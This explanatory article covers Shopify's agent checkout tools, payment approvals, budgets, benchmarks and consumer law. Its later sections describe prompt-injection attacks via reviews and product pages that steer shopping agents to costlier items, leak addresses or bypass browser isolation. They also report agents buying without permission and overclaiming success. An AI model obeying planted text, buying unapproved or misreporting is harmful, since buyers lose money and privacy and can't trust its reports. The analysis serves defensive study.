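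McSaveney notes that Shop Pay comes with Shopify Payments, the company's card-processing service. That covers most local stores in New Zealand, but Shopify Payments isn't available in every country. Merchants who don't use Shopify's store software can register for Shop Pay separately.

A store that accepts Shop Pay may not offer it for every order. Availability depends on the buyer's country, the currency, the contents of the cart and the merchant's settings, and it can change during checkout. If the buyer in the clothing shop decides to send the jumper to a friend abroad, Shop Pay could disappear from the options. Shopify therefore tells developers who use its server-side checkout to check the latest checkout object for accepted payment methods, and to check again whenever the address, delivery method or total changes.

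### How a browser agent can pay

If the buyer has logged in to Shop Pay, the agent can use a saved card. Once the buyer agrees to the order, the agent calls `complete_checkout` and Shopify charges the card. The agent never handles the card number.

If the buyer checks out as a guest, the agent can enter a billing address, normally the one the bank has on file for the card. The buyer then has to choose the payment method, according to McSaveney. The agent saves the buyer most of the typing but can't finish the purchase alone, because someone has to go to the payment form.

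The tools don't let an agent enter a new card, even if the buyer dictates the number in the chat. Buyers who want to pay with a card that isn't in Shop Pay have to enter it themselves.

This limit makes sense for security, for the same reason as hiding passwords from Muse's model, and it helps keep card numbers out of the agent's chat history. It also means agent companies don't have to follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security rules for businesses that handle card numbers. UCP similarly lets merchants accept cards through its checkout without becoming PCI DSS compliant.

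It also helps Shopify commercially. Shop Pay is the only route that lets a browser agent go from cart to receipt without the buyer touching the payment form. A buyer who prefers another payment service has to take over, so people who often shop through agents will have a reason to save a card with Shopify.

### What the agent sees of the card

When an agent connects to Shop Pay through Shopify's servers, the checkout object can include enough detail to tell the buyer's cards apart: each card's brand, last four digits, expiry date, issuing bank and any nickname the buyer gave it. Shopify's example is a Visa card from Chase labeled "Travel card •••• 1314". The fields don't include the full card number. The code that authorizes a payment goes only from the agent to the merchant, and the merchant never includes it in a reply.

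Shop tells buyers that a personal agent "can't access your payment details, such as credit card information". That is slightly overstated if the agent receives the fields in Shopify's specification, which include the card's last four digits and the name of the bank. Nobody can buy anything with those details alone, but a fraudster could use them to impersonate the bank more convincingly, for example by phoning the buyer about "your Chase card ending in 1314".

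Browser agents use the same checkout object, so they probably get a similar description. They can also read the page, where a shop normally shows which card it will charge. The exposure is more serious when the buyer types a new card number, because an agent that works from screenshots could capture it unless the agent's maker hides the payment fields or pauses the agent.

### What the buyer has to confirm

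Before placing an order, the agent must "show the buyer the current order and total" and get permission, according to Shopify's Checkout WebMCP documentation, which McSaveney quotes. The rule applies to each order. A buyer who starts by saying "get me a blue jumper" hasn't yet seen the order or its total.

The word "current" matters because the total can change during checkout. Suppose the buyer in the clothing shop agrees to pay $143.60 and then remembers the discount code, which lowers the total to $130.64. On a strict reading, the agent should show the order again, although few buyers would object to paying less. If the buyer had instead switched to a slower delivery method, the total would also fall, but the jumper might arrive after Friday. The agent should therefore show the whole order, including the address and delivery date, and not just the new price.

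Shopify doesn't specify how an agent should ask the buyer to confirm the order. The agent could show a summary in its chat panel and wait for a "yes", or direct the buyer to the checkout page, which contains the same information. The page is the better choice if there's any doubt, because its figures come straight from Shopify, whereas a model writing its own summary could leave something out.

Shopify's guides to carts and checkout and to the browser tools state that `complete_checkout` places the order after the buyer confirms it. Neither guide describes a record of the buyer's permission that the agent must send with the order. The agent seems to report the buyer's agreement just by making the call. If so, Shopify can't tell from the call whether the agent asked.

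Shopify has a stricter method for companies that run their own checkout pages, which can embed the Shop Pay Element, Shopify software that displays Shop Pay on the page. The buyer confirms the purchase inside Shop Pay, which issues a token for that one checkout. Before the merchant charges the buyer, Shop Pay compares the checkout with what the buyer confirmed, including the currency, destination, total and payment method. Shopify says Shop Pay refuses a checkout the confirmation doesn't cover. If the buyer confirmed $130.64 and the total then rose to $150, the payment would fail.

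Another server-side option is a Shop Pay "payment approval". The buyer approves the purchase with Shop, and the agent sends the approval's identifier with the order. In both cases the buyer gives permission to Shopify, so Shopify doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim that the buyer agreed.

The general standard, UCP, is also stricter. Unless the parties support AP2 mandates, it requires the user to finalise a checkout manually "through a trusted UI", meaning an interface that the agent can't operate or alter on the user's behalf. AP2 is the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, and its mandates are digitally signed records of what the buyer authorized. It's debatable whether a "yes" in an agent's chat panel meets UCP's requirement, because the panel belongs to the agent's maker and the agent presses the last button.

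### What always goes back to the buyer

Besides bank checks, the buyer always has to handle Shop Pay logins, required review steps and anything that a merchant's checkout app asks for.

Most of the bank checks use 3D Secure, which lets an online shop ask the bank that issued the card to verify that the cardholder is making the payment. The bank may approve the payment based on the details it receives, or ask the buyer for a code, a fingerprint or an approval in its app.

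The bank decides whether to ask the buyer, so the agent can't guarantee that an order will go through while the buyer is away. In the browser, the buyer can at least answer in the same tab.

The same check is harder for server-side agents to handle. If Shop Pay needs the buyer to authenticate a payment, the merchant may return the status `complete_in_progress` with an "action", a record containing the address of the page where the buyer has to respond. This status usually means the agent should wait, so an agent that overlooks the action could keep waiting without sending the buyer to that page. Shopify reduces this risk by having merchants send the action only to agents that have declared they can handle it. For other agents, the merchant escalates the checkout to the buyer in the usual way.

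### Spending up to a budget without approval

The buyer must confirm each order unless they turn on "Allow agent to pay for me", an optional Shop setting that lets a personal agent place orders without approval for each one. The buyer sets a weekly, monthly or total budget, either by choosing from a list of amounts or by entering one. They can check the remaining budget and withdraw the permission at any time in the Shop app.

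The setting is for people who connect an agent such as OpenClaw or Hermes to their Shop account through the Shop skill. Without it, the agent fills in a checkout and gives the buyer a link to review the order and pay.

Shopify's developer documentation calls this arrangement a "delegated budget". The buyer first links their Shop account to the agent, which receives an access token tied to that buyer. When the agent presents the token at a merchant's checkout, the checkout returns a list of the buyer's saved payment methods that shows which of them has a budget. To pay, the agent sends back the payment method's identifier, and the merchant's server handles the rest of the payment with Shop Pay.

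In Shopify's sample, the amounts are 80272 and 40136. If the checkout is in dollars, the limit is $802.72 a month, with $401.36 left. An agent could then place the $130.64 jumper order three times before it had to ask, so the budget limits the loss from mistaken orders but doesn't prevent them.

Shopify's specification for developers says that a budget can renew only monthly, but Shop's help page also lists weekly and total budgets. The help page is probably the better guide to what buyers see in the app, since it gives the steps for choosing each kind.

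Neither page describes a way to restrict the budget to certain shops or kinds of goods, so the buyer has to rely on instructions to the agent. For example, Shop suggests telling it not to buy from stores that don't accept returns. Shopify's systems can enforce the budget amount, but these instructions work only if the agent follows them.

The buyer may not be able to control which card Shop charges. Shop first tries the card the buyer used last and, if that fails, tries other valid cards in the wallet. Someone who keeps a personal card and a work card in Shop Pay could have a personal purchase charged to the work card.

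Connecting the agent also gives it access to the buyer's name, email address, phone number and default delivery address, as well as the spending limit and the order history in Shop. The history can include purchases from stores that don't use Shopify, if they emailed a receipt to the address connected to Shop.

*Direct Auth, Checkout, And Orders API*, an unofficial copy of the Shop skill's instructions from a site outside Shopify, tells the agent to verify the item, variant, quantity, price, shipping and total with the user before every purchase, and never to buy on "inferred or injected intent". If Shopify's current version contains the same text, an agent that follows it would ask for confirmation even when it has a budget, and the budget would serve mainly as a limit. But Shop's own help page plainly allows orders without manual approval.

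The budget appears to work only for agents that buy through Shopify's servers. A saved payment method with a budget shows up when the agent presents the buyer's access token, and Shopify says its browser tools don't accept authentication tokens. Shopify also says the browser version of `complete_checkout` places the order after the buyer confirms it, and mentions no exception for buyers who have set a budget. A program with both a browser and the Shop skill could use the budget, but it would have to leave the checkout page and buy through Shopify's servers.

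A browser agent's maker may offer standing permissions. Meta's Muse, for instance, lets a buyer approve a type of action for a period of time. Shopify's rule would still forbid the agent from placing an order the buyer hadn't seen, even if the buyer had clearly agreed to this with Meta.

The budget lets private individuals have an agent complete purchases through Shopify's servers, which developers of commercial agents were still asking Shopify to allow. Somebody with a personal agent can install the skill, link an account and turn on a setting. To keep the two groups apart, Shop prohibits using the skill for commercial products or to collect data from more than one Shop user. It also prohibits running the skill as a background process that accesses account data unless the account holder is "actively directing the agent on their own device".

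That last condition apparently means that a buyer who skips the approval still can't leave an agent to restock the kitchen unattended for a month. The policy is still much more permissive than Shopify's 2025 notice, which prohibited any process that completed a payment without a final review.

### What other payment companies offered

PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (2026), which came out 12 days before Shopify's checkout tools, describes WebMCP tools that let an agent search a shop, fill the cart and start the checkout. The buyer then moves to PayPal, logs in, chooses how to pay, reviews the transaction and approves it. This is more work for the buyer than Shopify's version, where a logged-in buyer can agree and let the agent place the order, but it gives PayPal the approval directly from the buyer. PayPal also made its tools optional and limited them to merchants on its Store Sync platform, whereas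 Shopify switched its tools on for every eligible checkout.

Stripe lets an agent request money for a purchase, which the buyer is notified of and approves in Link, Stripe's payment wallet. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Link then gives the agent a single-use card number or token. It can be limited by amount, currency and merchant, so a card approved for one shop could be declined at another. Stripe required approval for every request but planned to let agents spend within set limits without it, much as Shop's budget allows.

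Stripe was also working on purchases by browser agents. *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026) describes how the company used WebMCP to speed them up.

With Google Pay, the buyer can authorize an amount in advance. Google checks that the price matches that amount, buys the product with the buyer's chosen payment method and sends order updates. This suits someone who wants a particular pair of headphones whenever the price drops far enough. Shopify's browser rule wouldn't allow this kind of purchase, because the buyer has to see the current order first.

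In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, programmes that replace the card number with a token issued for a particular agent. The cardholder can limit what the agent spends. Because the card networks already connect banks with shops of all kinds, these programmes could eventually reach far more merchants than a single company's wallet.

None of these credentials works smoothly with Shopify's browser tools. An agent that obtained a one-time card from Link, for instance, would have a valid card number and the buyer's approval, but it couldn't enter the number through Checkout WebMCP, so the buyer would have to type it in.

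## Shopify's test of speed, cost and success

Shopify's case for the checkout tools is that an agent using them is faster, cheaper and more reliable than one that clicks through the page. Gil Greenberg, a product manager on its agentic commerce team, published a test of this on X. It compared 60 checkout attempts with the WebMCP tools against 60 with ordinary browser automation. Shopify repeated the results in its engineering account of 1 December 2026:

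| | WebMCP tools | Browser automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per attempt | 10.3 seconds | 27.4 seconds |
| Successful attempts | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Cost | 58% lower | (baseline) |

In that account, Weiss reports the figures but doesn't name the AI model or the tasks, or define success. McSaveney says the attempts ran on Shopify's own test shops and calls this "marking its own homework", but finds the direction of the result believable.

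The choice of shops matters because real merchants add things to their checkouts that the tools don't cover, such as gift messages and age checks, and a test shop may have none of these. Buyers also ask questions before they pay. Hunt (2026), in *Your Store Is 'Agent-Ready' By Default, We Tested 122 Shopify Stores*, found that agents could build a checkout but couldn't answer basic questions about delivery or cancellation. A buyer who wants to know whether an order can be cancelled might never reach the part that Shopify timed.

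The success rate also depends on whether a tester counts an attempt as successful when the agent reports that it has finished, or only when the shop's records contain the right order. *WebPageBench* (2026), which tests web agents on 152 tasks, found that agents reported success far more often than the page's event log showed, and the size of the gap depended on the software connecting the model to the browser. Shopify could easily have checked for an order after each attempt, but it would also have had to check details such as the delivery address.

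The 10.3 seconds probably doesn't include a real buyer's confirmation, because few people could read the items, address, delivery date and total in the time left during such a short run. If a buyer took 15 seconds to read and agree, the two times would rise to 25.3 and 42.4 seconds, and the tools would be 1.7 times as fast instead of 2.7. The buyer would still save 17 seconds but would notice the difference less.

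### How much could be luck

The difference in time is too large to be due to chance. With 60 attempts on each side, chance could plausibly produce a 17-second difference only if individual times had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of nearly 50 seconds. That would be very unusual when the average times were 10 and 27 seconds.

The gap in success is another matter. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of successes and failures, starts from the assumption that both methods are equally reliable. In that case, four of the 120 attempts were going to fail anyway, and it was a matter of luck which method they fell to. The first failure had a 60 in 120 chance of falling to browser automation. That leaves 59 of its attempts among the remaining 119, so the second had a 59 in 119 chance, and so on. The chance that all four fell to browser automation is:

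60/120 × 59/119 × 58/118 × 57/117 ≈ 0.059

This is close to the chance of tossing four heads in a row. The test doubles the figure to about 0.12 because the split would have been just as uneven if all four failures had been WebMCP's. This two-sided p-value means that two equally reliable methods would produce a split this uneven in about one of every eight such tests.

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With 60 attempts per method, reaching that threshold would have taken six failures with one method and none with the other. The result doesn't show that the methods are equally reliable, because the test was too small to tell. If Shopify had run 120 attempts with each method and seen the same failure rates, the p-value would have been below 0.01.

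A perfect score over 60 attempts is also consistent with a true failure rate of anything up to about 5%. If the tools failed in 1% of checkouts, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 55%. With a failure rate of 3%, the chance is about 16%, and with 5% it is slightly under 5%, the point at which statisticians usually stop treating luck as a reasonable explanation. A merchant with 1,000 agent checkouts a month could therefore see anywhere from zero to about 50 failures.

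Both calculations treat the attempts as independent. If Shopify repeated a few tasks many times, the 120 attempts provide less information than 120 independent attempts would, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

### Other tests of tools against clicking

The closest match to Shopify's test is nekuda's *WindTunnel benchmark run* (2026), because it used WebMCP itself. On 20 August, nekuda tested ten agents on 49 tasks across eight sites, for a total of 2,352 runs. Five agents used WebMCP tools. The others used screenshots, the accessibility tree, or the page's structure together with a screenshot. The WebMCP agents succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 84% to 94% for the others. They typically took 7 or 8 seconds per task, while the others took 22 to 45. nekuda is independent of Shopify but has much the same commercial interest in the result.

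Four of the tasks were what nekuda calls transactions, which took 8 to 15 steps and most resemble a checkout. In one, the agent had to register two people for a workshop and confirm that the registration had gone through. All 48 runs succeeded. The WebMCP agents' median times ranged from 10 to 18 seconds, and the other agents' from 47 to 121. Compared with these times, Shopify's 10.3 seconds looks plausible, and its 27.4 seconds looks quick for an agent that clicks. Shopify therefore doesn't seem to have picked a slow agent for its comparison, unless its checkouts were easier than nekuda's tasks.

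WebMCP agents were no more successful than the others on these transactions. nekuda counted a task as solved if most of an agent's attempts at it passed. By this measure, the WebMCP agents solved 15 of 20 combinations of task and agent, and the others solved 16. All five WebMCP agents solved the same three tasks and failed the fourth. Because these agents were built on models from several companies, the fault probably lies in the site's tools or in the task.

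Failures clustered among the screenshot agents too. When nekuda asked for a list of the services a studio offered, all 15 attempts from screenshots failed, while every other attempt succeeded. Because failures cluster this way, repeated attempts at one task provide less evidence than attempts at many different tasks.

An academic comparison found more mixed results. In *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, from finding a particular processor to completing a purchase. One agent clicked through the pages, using the accessibility tree without screenshots, and another called MCP tools on the shops' servers. Averaged over four models, using MCP tools instead of clicking cut the time per task from 291 seconds to 62 and the cost from $0.52 to $0.27. Completion improved much less,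 from 57% to 62%.

Steiner and colleagues also report the 15 tasks that involved filling a cart or checking out:

| Model | Completed by clicking | Completed with tools | Time by clicking | Time with tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 73% | 79 s | 13 s |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 93% | 395 s | 88 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | 67% | 153 s | 160 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 93% | 189 s | 40 s |

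Tools saved time for three of the four models and raised completion for a different set of three. GPT-4.1 completed every task by clicking and did worse with tools, possibly because each simulated shop had its own tool names and data formats, and agents often had to search for a product's identifier before they could add it to the cart. Shopify's tools are the same on every store, which should make them easier to use. With 15 tasks per model, one task changes the completion rate by almost seven percentage points, so luck could explain some of these differences. All four models were old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better with either method.

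Agents with tools can also complete far fewer tasks than agents that operate a browser. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents with four models on 729 tasks in three business systems, one of which is made by the researchers' employer, ServiceNow. Agents with MCP tools completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, depending on the model, while agents that operated a browser completed 69% to 80%. But the agents with MCP tools cost much less, at $0.11 to $0.58 per task against $0.43 to $3.97.

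The main problem was that the tools didn't cover every task. An agent asked to order an iPad Pro found it in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering, so it filed a support ticket. (The browser agent also failed, after getting lost in a page embedded in another page.) The researchers used publicly available sets of tools and didn't add to them. On ServiceNow's own system, agents had 83 narrow tools and completed at most 18.5% of the tasks. On another system, agents with seven general tools completed between 55% and 63% with the three models whose results are clearest. Giving agents one general tool that could make any request closed most of the gap, so the researchers don't blame MCP itself.

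Shopify is better placed because it wrote tools for a checkout that it runs, and an ordinary order needs only a few kinds of change. The coverage problem returns when a merchant's app requires a field that the tools don't cover. The agent then has to stop for the buyer, though an agent that clicks might have filled in the field. Shopify measured the tools on checkouts it chose, so merchants' results will depend on how many of their own checkouts are similar.

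All these tests compare tools with today's pages. None tried the better-labelled pages that Apple's WebKit team would prefer. In August, Farolino asked W3C's Technical Architecture Group for evidence that better HTML could do the job as well. He cited studies by independent developers that found WebMCP "3-8x cheaper" and "4-5x faster" than operating the page, though he linked to only one report. He also wrote that Microsoft and Google had found it far better for people using their agents, but gave no figures. Such results are evidence against the claim that agents can manage well enough with current pages, but not against WebKit's claim that those pages could be improved.

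### The case for smaller models

Clicking agents will improve as their models do, which could shrink Shopify's advantage. Weiss accepts that the models will get better, but says "no one wants to mow their lawn with a jet engine". He thinks people should be able to browse with simple models, perhaps ones that run on their own devices.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Choosing among a few described tools is easier than finding the right button in a screenshot. A model running on the buyer's own device would have no fee per use and wouldn't have to send the contents of the checkout to an AI company.

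But the evidence for small models is thinner than the evidence for speed. In the Mannheim shops, GPT-5 mini completed 67% of the cart and checkout tasks with tools, compared with 53% by clicking, but this was well short of the full GPT-5's 93%. It also used almost twice as many tokens with the tools and took slightly longer. Shopify hasn't named the model it tested, so its published figures can't show whether the tools make a small model a good substitute for a large one. The company could easily repeat its test with a small model.

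In nekuda's test, a typical task cost between 0.4 and 1.1 cents with WebMCP and between 2 and 11 cents without it. A buyer would hardly notice a saving of a few cents on a $130 order, but it could determine whether a company can afford to run an agent for millions of people, perhaps free of charge.

### Problems on live stores

Some of the difficulties with WebMCP appear only when many sites and agents use it. In March, Weiss raised what the WebMCP group called the "M:N problem", according to a meeting log from W3C (2026). "M:N" is engineers' shorthand for a many-to-many relationship, here presumably between several agents and several sources of tools. For example, a shop's own chat assistant and the agent in the buyer's browser could both try to change the same cart.

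The group discussed the problem when considering a proposed interface that would let agents inside a page use the tools the site has declared. It also considered suggestions from a participant with experience of cryptocurrency software, under the heading "Pointer Locks for Agents & Agent whitelisting". A pointer lock gives one web page sole control of the mouse, so the first idea would presumably let only one agent control the page at a time. A whitelist would admit only approved agents, which would prevent some conflicts. But someone would have to decide which agents to approve, and Shopify's browser tools currently work without such a list.

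An agent can also lose the result of a successful order when the page changes, as Shopify warns developers. A version of WebMCP that delivered the result across the page change would save time and remove one reason for an agent to retry the order.

Shopify also still lacks the reports on agents' success that Weiss asked the group about in August. It can count completed orders on live stores, but without those reports it can't tell whether an agent failed or the buyer changed their mind.

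## Wrong orders, manipulated agents and liability

An agent can complete a checkout without an error and still buy something the buyer doesn't want. Tests like Shopify's can't detect this because they only measure whether the agent finishes. Researchers have therefore studied how agents choose products by showing them mock listings, changing one detail at a time and counting what the agents buy.

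### How agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a shop page that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick one for a typical person, and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the two on the right. The researchers estimated that a product Claude chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row.

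Labels and ratings mattered too. The table shows what would happen to a product that each model would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

These figures come from a logit model, a standard statistical model of choice in which each change multiplies the odds of a purchase. Claude's coefficient for "Overall Pick" is 1.06, so "Overall Pick" multiplies the odds by e^1.06, or about 2.89. A 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, becomes odds of 2.89 to 9, or a 24.3% chance.

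Sellers can also influence agents through wording. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on which model did the buying. Most rewrites made no detectable difference, but one raised the share by 23.6 points.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase such wording can offset. They showed models two closely matched products, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. Their 113,472 trials covered seven models and two types of product, headphones and coffee machines. Six of the wordings they tried won at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase they could offset ranged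 from 1.6% to 21.4%. Paying more isn't always a mistake, because a true claim of popularity is useful information, but the agents had no way to check whether the claim was true.

Agents that call tools instead of looking at the page are also subject to these effects. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a ranked list of product data, position and labels still affected what the models chose, and telling them to ignore position barely helped. Shopify's `search_catalog` also returns a list of products, so whoever controls the order of such a list has some influence over what agents buy. In *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*, Manic (2026) raises a similar concern about Walmart, which decides which products Meta's Muse can choose from. Neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks those products.

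Agents that compare several shops can favour whichever offer arrives first. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's simulated market, businesses sent offers to buyers' agents, and every model tested showed this bias strongly. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. In the least lopsided result, GPT-4.1 still took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. In such a market, a shop would gain more by answering quickly than by charging less.

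Most of these models are old by now. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models, including the more recent GPT-5.4, on 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. Five small or older models picked whichever hotel came first 88% to 100% of the time. More capable models responded consistently to price and quality but disagreed about how much quality was worth. Given the same choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for an extra point in a hotel's review score, while the smallest model in its family would pay $500. A cheaper model may therefore spend more of the buyer's money, which complicates Weiss's hope that buyers could shop with small models.

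The strongest objection to this evidence is that the buyers in these experiments said very little about what they wanted. When Allouah and colleagues specified a budget, colour or brand, the newest models they tested almost never chose the wrong product. A buyer who asks for a medium blue jumper from a particular shop therefore takes much less risk than one who asks for "a good jumper" from anywhere. The checkout tools don't change the risk for either buyer, because the agent has chosen the product before it reaches checkout. Human shoppers also favour products at the top of a page and products with badges.

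### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the placing of text where an AI agent will read it, to make the agent act against its user's wishes. It goes further than a seller writing "our best-selling model" to persuade the agent. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the contents of the page as one stream of text. Developers can train a model to treat the page as information rather than instructions, but the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish the two.

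On a shop's site, sellers write the product descriptions and strangers write the reviews. WebMCP adds tool names and descriptions written by the site's developers. Chrome for Developers warns agent makers that both these definitions and the tools' results can contain hidden instructions. Even an honest shop can pass on a malicious review, and putting the review into structured data doesn't make it safer.

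*AgentLAB* (2026) tested agents on finding cheap products. They did almost perfectly when the shop had not been tampered with, but text planted in search results and product pages led them to choose products two to three times as expensive. In one example, the cheapest product cost $13.71 and the agent bought one for $49.99.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, planted instructions only where real sellers or reviewers could put them. They tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Those aimed at the buyer, such as an unwanted purchase or the disclosure of personal details, succeeded about half the time and usually didn't disrupt the buyer's original task. A buyer who checks only that the right jumper arrived wouldn't notice that the agent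 had also revealed a home address.

AI companies report much lower attack success rates for newer models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 5 improved more in resistance to prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety. In February, a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reported. After 200 attempts, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These tests differ too much to form a single trend, but newer models are clearly becoming more resistant to attack.

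A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring in a real shop than in a test, because every agent that opens a product page may read the same malicious review, and attackers can keep rewriting the review until it works. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically consistent with a true rate of about 2%, and real attackers won't limit themselves to the tested scenarios. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though PromptArmor sells security services and its benchmark covers office work rather than shopping.

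The damage can also spread beyond the shop. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's data. In four of the seven, text on one page could make the agent bypass that barrier.

According to Chrome's guidance, nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, so agent makers need protection outside it. The guidance recommends restricting an agent to the sites its task requires, assuming that a tool changes something unless its description or label clearly states otherwise, and asking the user to confirm actions. It also suggests having a second model compare each planned action with the user's request, as Google does in its own browser. According to Google's *Chrome Security*, the second model never sees the untrusted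 page, so text on the page can't reach it directly.

### What the checkout tools prevent

Shopify's checkout tools make some attacks harder. They don't accept new card numbers or reveal stored ones in full, so an injected instruction can't use them to steal a card. The store calculates the total, and `update_checkout` ignores changes to the items. Shopify also writes the tools' descriptions, so a dishonest merchant has less room to hide instructions in them than on the storefront.

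The tools can't undo earlier manipulation. If a review has persuaded the agent to choose the $49.99 product, the checkout will process the order correctly. A manipulated agent can also go back to the storefront, change the cart and return to checkout. The delivery address is probably the most serious weakness, because the agent has to be able to change it. An attacker who got an agent to enter a different address could receive goods the buyer paid for.

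Shopify tells developers to treat text from merchants and other people in tool results "as data, not instructions". This is good advice, but models can't reliably tell the two apart. A manipulated agent may also stop using the tools and click on the page instead.

### Who checks that the buyer agreed

Shopify's rule that buyers must see and approve each order should catch many of these problems. Someone who expected to pay about $14 will probably object to $49.99. But Shopify apparently has to rely on the agent's report that the buyer agreed.

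A careless agent might treat the buyer's original request as permission to buy. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) studied when models buy without asking. They gave sixteen models a shopping task, told them the user didn't want to be disturbed unless necessary, and varied the evidence about the product, the price, the return policy and the time pressure. Fifteen people, putting themselves in the shopper's place, judged whether the agent should refuse to buy, ask first or buy automatically.

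The models made purchases that these people would not have allowed. They bought products that suited the shopper poorly, and sometimes bought even after noting that important product information was missing. When the only warning sign was a seller with no ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought, but the models that bought most often did so in 93% to 100% of cases.

Shopify's rule requires the agent to always ask, which is simpler than the judgment these models had to make. An agent maker could enforce the rule in software outside the model by blocking the call until the buyer presses a button. The danger is greater if the rule is only one of the model's instructions, because it may conflict with a buyer's instruction such as "don't bother me unless you have to".

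A deceived agent is harder to guard against, because it may ask for approval but describe the order wrongly. For example, it could change the delivery address and still tell the buyer that the jumper is going to their home. The checkout page would show the new address, but a buyer who reads only the chat wouldn't see it. This makes confirmation weaker for agents like Muse, because the buyer may not be watching its cloud browser.

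A buyer's honest approval also has limits, because the agent may have influenced the choice. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. They made their own choices, as buyers approving an order do, but they chose sponsored e-books much more often when an AI assistant actively promoted the books in conversation than when the books had a prominent place in search results. The persuaded group wasn't significantly more willing to give up their book for a dollar, so the experiments didn't show that they regretted their choices.

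The gap existed before September. An agent that clicks through a page can press the order button without asking anyone, and the store has no record of the conversation either. Shopify at least gave agent makers a clear rule and a single call to control, but it also made unapproved orders easier to place. It already has a stronger method in the Shop Pay Element, which compares the checkout with what the buyer confirmed.

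WebMCP may eventually offer something similar. Chrome's guidance for tool developers (2026) mentions `requestUserInteraction()`, a function in the draft specification that lets a running tool request input from the user. If `complete_checkout` used it to show the order in a window that the agent couldn't operate, Shopify would no longer have to rely on the agent to confirm that the user had approved the order.

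### What can still stop an unwanted order

The agent can finish a purchase only with a payment method the buyer has already saved. This keeps out stolen cards but offers little protection against unwanted orders, which would charge the buyer's own card.

A bank may stop a payment that looks fraudulent, but it has no reason to suspect an order for a jumper in the wrong size, especially if it comes from the buyer's usual computer. European banks ask buyers to approve payments more often, because EU payment rules generally require two forms of identification for online payments. The approval is tied to the amount and the recipient, so the check could reveal a wrong price or an unfamiliar shop, but not a wrong delivery address. Banks can also skip it for some small or low-risk payments.

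UCP requires the merchant to send a confirmation email once a checkout is complete. A buyer who reads it promptly may be able to cancel before the order ships. After that, they have to rely on returning the goods.

EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason, although they may have to pay the return postage and usually can't return custom-made goods. Buyers in the EU can therefore get a refund for many of an agent's mistakes without anyone having to decide who was at fault. The United States has no general federal right to return an online purchase, so buyers there usually depend on the shop's policy. This is a good reason for an agent to check the policy before ordering.

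### Whether the buyer has a contract

If the shop refuses a refund, the buyer might argue that they never agreed to the purchase, but US law makes this difficult. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 under which automated systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act prevents a court from rejecting a contract just because an "electronic agent" was involved, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

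Neither law settles when an agent's action is attributable to the buyer if the agent ignored its instructions. The American Law Institute's 2006 *Restatement of Agency*, which US courts often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The Ninth Circuit similarly called Perplexity's Assistant a tool that the buyer used to enter Amazon's computers. That case concerned hacking law, so it doesn't decide who owes money for an order. But if courts applied the same reasoning to orders, the argument that helped agents gain access to stores would also make buyers responsible for what the agents did there.

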